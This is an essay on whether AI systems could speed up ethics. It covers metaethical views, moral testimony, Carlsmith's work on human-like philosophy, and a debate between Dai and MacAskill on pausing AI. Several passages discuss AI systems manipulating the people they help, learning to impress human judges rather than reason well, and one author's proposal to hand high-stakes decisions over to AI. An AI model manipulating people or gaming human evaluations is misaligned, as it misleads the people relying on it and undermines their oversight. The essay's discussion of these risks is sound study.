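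A computer could also simulate twenty years of life under a new rule in a few hours. This might replace some pilot studies, for example by showing that a plan for sharing income gives everybody a reason to leave at 30. It can't yet replace the trial itself because, as with simulated policies, nobody can check the predictions for a way of life that nobody has tried. Anderson's complaint about imaginary cases also applies, since the purpose of the trial is to find out where our expectations are wrong.

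The most promising shortcut is to ask people who already live differently. If some villages have shared their income for forty years, a second generation has already grown up with the practice, and AI interviewers could talk to everyone there in a week. Mill thought other people's customs were evidence of what their experience had taught them, but he warned that their experience might be too narrow, that they might have misinterpreted it, or that what suited them might not suit someone else.

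Paul adds a warning about relying on what converts say. Suppose every vampire you meet says that becoming one was wonderful and that you should do it too. They may have discovered something, or the bite may make people say that. It would help to know how many vampires would change back if they could. Similarly, an interviewer should look for people who have left the income-sharing villages as well as those who stayed, and ask which way people move when they are free to choose.

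The best reports would come from people questioned both before and after the change. The Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a colleague, Xie, survey expecting parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they have learned something they couldn't have learned otherwise. With AI interviewers, Paul and Xie could question a million expecting parents this week, but they would have to wait until the babies were born to ask the second set of questions.

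## Whether ethics needs human input at all

Paul and Xie have to wait for the babies because they want to know what real parents come to value. Waiting makes sense only if real people's values affect the answer. If a computer could work out by pure reasoning how much a life a century from now counts, the city wouldn't need the survey, the interviews or the assembly, though it might still hold them as a courtesy.

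Whether a computer could do ethics without human input depends on what makes moral claims true or justified. This question belongs to metaethics, and philosophers disagree about it at least as much as they disagree about the trolley problem.

### Moral truths that don't depend on us

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Many also think that we discover the basic ones by reasoning, much as we discover that there are infinitely many prime numbers. On that view, people started the study of ethics, as they started arithmetic, but a machine could continue either one without them.

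Bentham's Bulldog argues that the machine would probably be quick because philosophy is mostly *a priori*, meaning that we can do it without observing anything. The example given is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. No physical experiment would help you decide. An AI system could think about the problem as fast as its hardware allowed, while systems designing new drugs would have to wait for lab results.

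Estimates of how long humanity should spend on such questions have shrunk accordingly. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, recalls that in 2018 the philosopher William MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. Torges has the impression that people in the field now take seriously the idea that weeks or months might be enough. This is arithmetically plausible, since ten billion AI systems, each thinking 10,000 times faster than a person, would do as much thinking in one year, and each could follow a train of thought that would take a person 10,000 years.

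The argument that more computing power would speed up ethics assumes that philosophy is *a priori*, meaning that it doesn't depend on observation. One of the essay's examples of something we know but can't verify is that stars go on existing after they have receded too far for us to see. A reader objected that we believe this because of physics, which rests on a great many observations, and that ethics advances in the same way. The reader is right about the stars, and many ethical questions depend on observation too. For example, nobody can find out by reasoning alone whether lobsters feel pain. A realist can still reply that the principle "pain is bad" doesn't depend on any discovery about lobsters. The argument therefore works best for basic principles, and much less well for practical questions such as what to eat.

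A machine might also lack something people use to grasp the basic principles. If it can't feel pain, perhaps it can't see what is bad about pain. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI systems pick up human intuitions from their training data, and that we should build conscious ones to do the moral thinking if consciousness turns out to be necessary. But a system that learned from the writing of millions of people to call pain bad still relies on human input, although people supplied that input years ago and nobody has to wait for it.

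The essay's main reason for optimism is that humans already seem to have some philosophical knowledge. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, not for getting Newcomb's problem right, but that selection made them clever, and the cleverness also worked on philosophy. Developers will aim at clear thinking more directly than evolution did, so their systems should end up better at it.

In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street drew nearly the opposite conclusion from evolution. We feel strongly that we should look after our own children. Our ancestors would have evolved that feeling whether or not it was true, because those who lacked it left fewer descendants. If moral truth is independent of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our evolved feelings to match it. Realists answer that reasoning can correct the feelings, as it has corrected our intuitions about physics, but physicists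 could use experiments to find out which intuitions to give up.

Bentham's Bulldog also raises the old objection to reflective equilibrium that careful reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent. The hope is that enough competence reveals the truth of a moral theory, just as some competence in biology reveals the truth of evolution. This comparison is weaker than it looks because biologists also had physical evidence, such as fossils.

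So compute would be enough only if moral truths exist, reasoning can reach them, and the system starts from intuitions good enough for reasoning to work on. Since all three must hold, Bentham's Bulldog's 60% estimate seems a little high, though nobody has a good way to calculate such a number. The estimate also doesn't include a guess about when AI would find the right answers.

### What better versions of us would endorse

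Other philosophers think that moral truth depends on the attitudes people would have under ideal conditions. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. His ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine what everyone involved would experience, is impartial, calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

Street's own view, a kind of constructivism, has no such observer. On this view, a person has reason to do whatever follows from their own values together with the facts. Street accepts the uncomfortable implication that a perfectly consistent person who valued torture above everything else would have reason to torture, but she thinks such a person would be very unlike any real human being.

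Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested in 2004 that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". This proposal about what to build doesn't require a theory of what moral truth is.

All of these views require facts about human beings, because each starts from human reactions or values, but none requires anyone to attend a meeting. If a program could predict what the resident would think after learning everything relevant, the city could learn what it wanted to know from the prediction.

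Bentham's Bulldog thinks ethics would be easier for AI if it depended on what we would care about under other conditions, because we can verify that. This is partly right. Researchers could ask a program to predict how a thousand people's views will change after a month with the best arguments on both sides, then test the prediction by giving those people the arguments for a month. But they can't test what someone would care about if they knew all the facts. As with long-range forecasts, success over a month would be some evidence that the program could predict people's views after a lifetime of study, but rather weak evidence that it could predict their views if they were omniscient.

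A deeper difficulty is that there may be no single answer to what the resident would think if she were better informed. One program might simulate her learning about the suffering of future generations before she learns about people who are poor today. Another might reverse the order, and a third might make her far more intelligent before she learns anything. Anna and Ben ended up with different rules about promises after making different but equally sensible adjustments, and professional philosophers' verdicts depend on which trolley case they read first. All three programs might simulate the resident perfectly and still produce different conclusions. There would then be nothing left to verify, because each conclusion would be the correct result of its own procedure.

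Suppose the city runs a thousand such idealisations, and 930 versions of the resident think future lives count equally while 70 don't. Firth's definition requires every ideal observer to approve, so 93% isn't enough. Richard Brandt objected in the 1950s that two ideal observers might well disagree. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict, which is safer but leaves the hard cases unresolved. The resident could choose the procedure herself, but then her present, uninformed self would make the most important decision. A better-informed version of her could choose instead, but we don't know which version to ask.

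The choice of procedure can matter a great deal. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes that if there are no moral facts, AI systems should act as if they answered to a parliament of the views that humans would hold after ideal reflection. In the example, 50% of the seats go to totalists, who want as much total welfare as possible. Another 30% go to people who hold a person-affecting view, roughly that an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody. The remaining 20% go to critical-level theorists, who think that an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level.

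In a made-up example, the same resources could support either a trillion lives with a welfare of 1 each or a billion lives with a welfare of 10 each, and the critical level is 2.

| Future | Value to totalists | Value to critical-level theorists |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion lives at 1 | 1,000 billion | −1,000 billion |
| A billion lives at 10 | 10 billion | 8 billion |

Totalists think the second future is worth 1% of the first, and critical-level theorists think the first is a disaster. If the parliament decided by simple majority, totalists would need only slightly more than their 50% of the seats to get whatever they wanted, and a different order of arguments might give them the extra seats. The outcome would depend less on a few seats if the parliament bargained, but somebody would have to choose the bargaining rules.

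According to Forethought's summary of an interview, Bentham's Bulldog would rather tell AI systems to do what is objectively good than what humans would want on reflection, and expects the two to converge in the end. They will converge if reflection leads people to moral truths, but there is no reason why they should if reflection mainly makes people more consistent.

### When people have to take part

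On some views, even a perfect prediction leaves out something essential. Jürgen Habermas, after whom Google DeepMind's researchers named their mediator, holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as participants in a practical discourse, a discussion that excludes nobody relevant and in which only the better argument counts.

Habermas insisted on real discussion, although the word "could" seems to leave room for a program to predict what everyone could accept. People are the final authority on their own interests, and others who try to work out those interests for them are likely to get them wrong. People can also misdescribe their own interests, so they have to explain themselves to others who may disagree. If a program simulated the discussion, nobody in it would have the standing to say that they had been misunderstood.

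This gives human participation a role in moral justification itself, in addition to the role consent plays in politics. The standard is very hard to meet. No real discussion has included everyone affected by a rule about climate change, most of whom haven't been born. Habermas's followers can treat the standard as an ideal that real discussions approach, but then they have to explain why a short discussion among a few living people comes closer to it than a very good simulation that includes the unborn. The answer seems obvious for a dispute between neighbours, but not for nuclear waste.

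Alison Hills argues for human involvement on different grounds. In a 2009 article she describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Philosophers call this relying on moral testimony. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. If she did, she could explain it in her own words and work out what it implies about leather or oysters without asking her friend again. Hills thinks we should aim for understanding, partly because acting well involves acting for the right reasons.

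The philosopher David Enoch defends deferring to people whose moral judgment is more reliable than your own. He argues that if your action may wrong other people, and you know that somebody else judges such matters better, insisting on your own judgment puts those people at greater risk for the sake of your moral development. This argument is persuasive when the stakes are high and there is no time to think the question through. It is less persuasive as a way to live, since somebody who understands nothing about morality can't tell when the adviser is wrong.

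Hills's view is compatible with moral realism. Someone could hold that a computer might discover every moral truth in an afternoon and that people would still need decades to understand them. Torges similarly distinguishes learning, which means forming more accurate beliefs, from becoming, which means changing what we value. Torges argues that AI can speed up learning but that becoming happens at a human pace.

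More computing power could give everyone a patient tutor, which would help a lot, but the lessons would still take time. If it takes 20 hours to understand one hard moral question, someone who studied for an hour a week would need about 19 years to get through 50 questions.

People might also ignore what they learned. Bentham's Bulldog expects that if AI systems gave people advice very different from what they already believed, many wouldn't believe it and others wouldn't care, and takes this as a reason to let AI systems make the decisions. Hills's view suggests explaining the reasons better instead, but people might not listen to those either.

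### Doing philosophy the way humans would

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, gives a different account of what human input contributes. He argues that philosophy is largely a way of extending concepts to cases we haven't met before. We know what "honest" means among friends and colleagues, but an AI system that can predict how you will react to every possible wording has to work out what honesty requires of it in a position nobody has been in.

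There may be no objectively correct way to extend a moral concept. Carlsmith's example is whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. Different ways of extending the same values could give different verdicts, and we might care about using a particular way simply because it is ours. If so, humans would supply the method as well as the starting judgments, and teaching AI systems ethics would be more like bringing them up in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

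Carlsmith separates being able to do this kind of philosophy from being disposed to do it. A superintelligent system would know how humans would extend their ethics, just as a good con artist knows what honesty requires. Making the system reason that way is harder. More computing power should help with the ability, but it could make an unwanted disposition more dangerous.

Manipulation is the case that worries Carlsmith most. Direct brainwashing clearly counts as manipulation, but it is much less clear whether emotional rhetoric does. A very capable system would constantly face borderline cases, and it couldn't always ask people what to do, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or leave too little time. Worse, the system might predict that people would say yes or no depending on how it phrased the question. It would then have to decide which phrasing was fair before asking,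 which is the kind of question it needed people to answer.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that we need to solve ethics before building such systems. People constantly get philosophical questions wrong without disastrous results, and many strange cases matter less because they are strange. Developers could first build AI systems that follow instructions and don't seize power, which doesn't require subtle philosophy, and then use them to work on the remaining philosophical questions. Manipulation is an exception, because these systems could manipulate the people they were helping.

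Compute would be useful for one of Carlsmith's suggestions, which is to let AI systems reflect on their values in a contained setting, perhaps even modify themselves, and see what values they end up with. A thousand copies could do this at once from slightly different starting points. If they ended up with different values, that would be a good reason not to trust any one of them. Agreement would show that their reflection was stable, but not that it was right. Carlsmith points out that even agreement among people doesn't feel like "ground truth" in ethics, whereas researchers learning to judge forecasts can at least practise on short-term ones.

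In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Wei Dai objected that the essay understates the difficulties. Human evaluations don't seem safe when a superhuman system is optimising to score well on them, and AI systems may look philosophically competent while missing important parts of what people do. Dai also pointed out that people disagree so much about philosophy that many of their approaches to it must be wrong. Developers then seem left with either imposing their own tradition on everybody else without consent or building systems that reproduce the whole range of human traditions, mistakes included.

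Different humans might want different kinds of philosophy, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI to do philosophy "the way humans would". Carlsmith accepts this, and treats choosing whose version to use as similar to choosing whose wishes an AI should follow. That describes the problem fairly but doesn't settle whose version to use.

### Handing over or pausing first

Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions eventually, because they could be more virtuous than people, more intelligent and much faster. The systems would first have to show strong evidence of good motives, stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and a record of sound decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. Philosophers could also judge whether the systems were better at philosophy than the best humans, though this test would have all the problems of grading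 moral arguments.

Dai would rather pause AI development for decades. In an online exchange with MacAskill, he argued that defending people against persuasive AI may require understanding what good philosophical reasoning is, and that philosophers could need decades to work this out. Until then, AI systems might only learn to impress human judges.

MacAskill favours slowing down too, but thinks short delays bring most of the benefit. He suggested that the value of time grows at most as fast as its logarithm. If it grows that fast, every doubling is worth the same, so going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve.

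Dai replied that this changes if several problems all have to be solved for the future to go well. To illustrate, he gave the formula

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

If f(x) is the chance of solving one problem during a delay of x years, the chance of solving all four independent problems of this kind is f(x)⁴.

| Years of delay | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
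| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds only half as much as the first if there is one problem, but slightly more than the first if there are four (27 percentage points versus 25). With four problems, going from six months to a year adds only about one point. This assumes that all four must be solved; if solving three would still produce a good future, the early years would add more. Nobody knows how many problems there are or how closely they are linked. The formula also doesn't account for whether a thirty-year pause is achievable.

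Another participant described a position that would make the pause less attractive. On this view, the people who would otherwise make the decisions are political leaders and company bosses in a hurry, not the world's best philosophers taking their time, and today's AI models may already reason about ethics better than those leaders and bosses do. Dai answered that AI systems might give very different answers to different people, and wondered what Grok, the chatbot from one of Elon Musk's companies, tells Musk about philosophy.

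Although Dai expected moral philosophy to be one of the last activities to benefit from computers, he also wrote that AI might accelerate philosophy much more than science, because science has to wait for experiments and philosophy seemingly doesn't. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same argument for optimism. Dai's two remarks are compatible if we distinguish producing philosophy from knowing whether it is any good. AI could produce philosophy quickly because it wouldn't have to wait for experiments, but it would also have no experiments to catch its mistakes.

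### How much each view would let us speed up

The table applies the three views to the tasks that make up ethics, assuming very good AI systems. The middle column also assumes that somebody has settled how to idealise people.

| Task | Moral truth is independent of us | Morality is what idealised people would endorse | Actual people must accept or understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for contradictions | Fast | Fast | Fast, but people have to follow the result |
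| Tracing consequences | Fast where data exist | Fast where data exist | Fast where data exist |
| Fitting principles to judgments | Fast, but may yield only coherence | Fast | People have to do it themselves |
| Collecting intuitions | Useful as evidence, perhaps replaceable | Human data first, then predictions | Live people have to answer |
| Value articulation | Not essential | Predictable in principle | Human pace |
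| Arguing | Fast, if something can judge the arguments | Fast, with predicted reactions as the judge | Fast to write, slow to take in |
| Deliberation | Not essential | Simulation could replace it | Human pace |
| Learning from experience | Needed only for facts | Simulation could replace it, if accurate | Human pace |

"Not essential" means not essential for finding the truth. A realist may still think a town should vote on its hospital. Someone who accepts Hills's view can use the first column for discovering moral truths and the last column for understanding them.

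The first two rows hardly vary between columns, so a city can invest in checking its principles and predicting outcomes without taking sides in metaethics. The biggest differences are in value articulation, deliberation and learning from experience, where the same program could replace the human work on one view and only prepare for it on another. The city can't find out by experiment which view is correct. Bentham's Bulldog notes that we can't verify even the claim that moral facts consist in our idealised attitudes, so a city that followed an AI system's advice to rely on predictions would first have to accept a philosophical argument.
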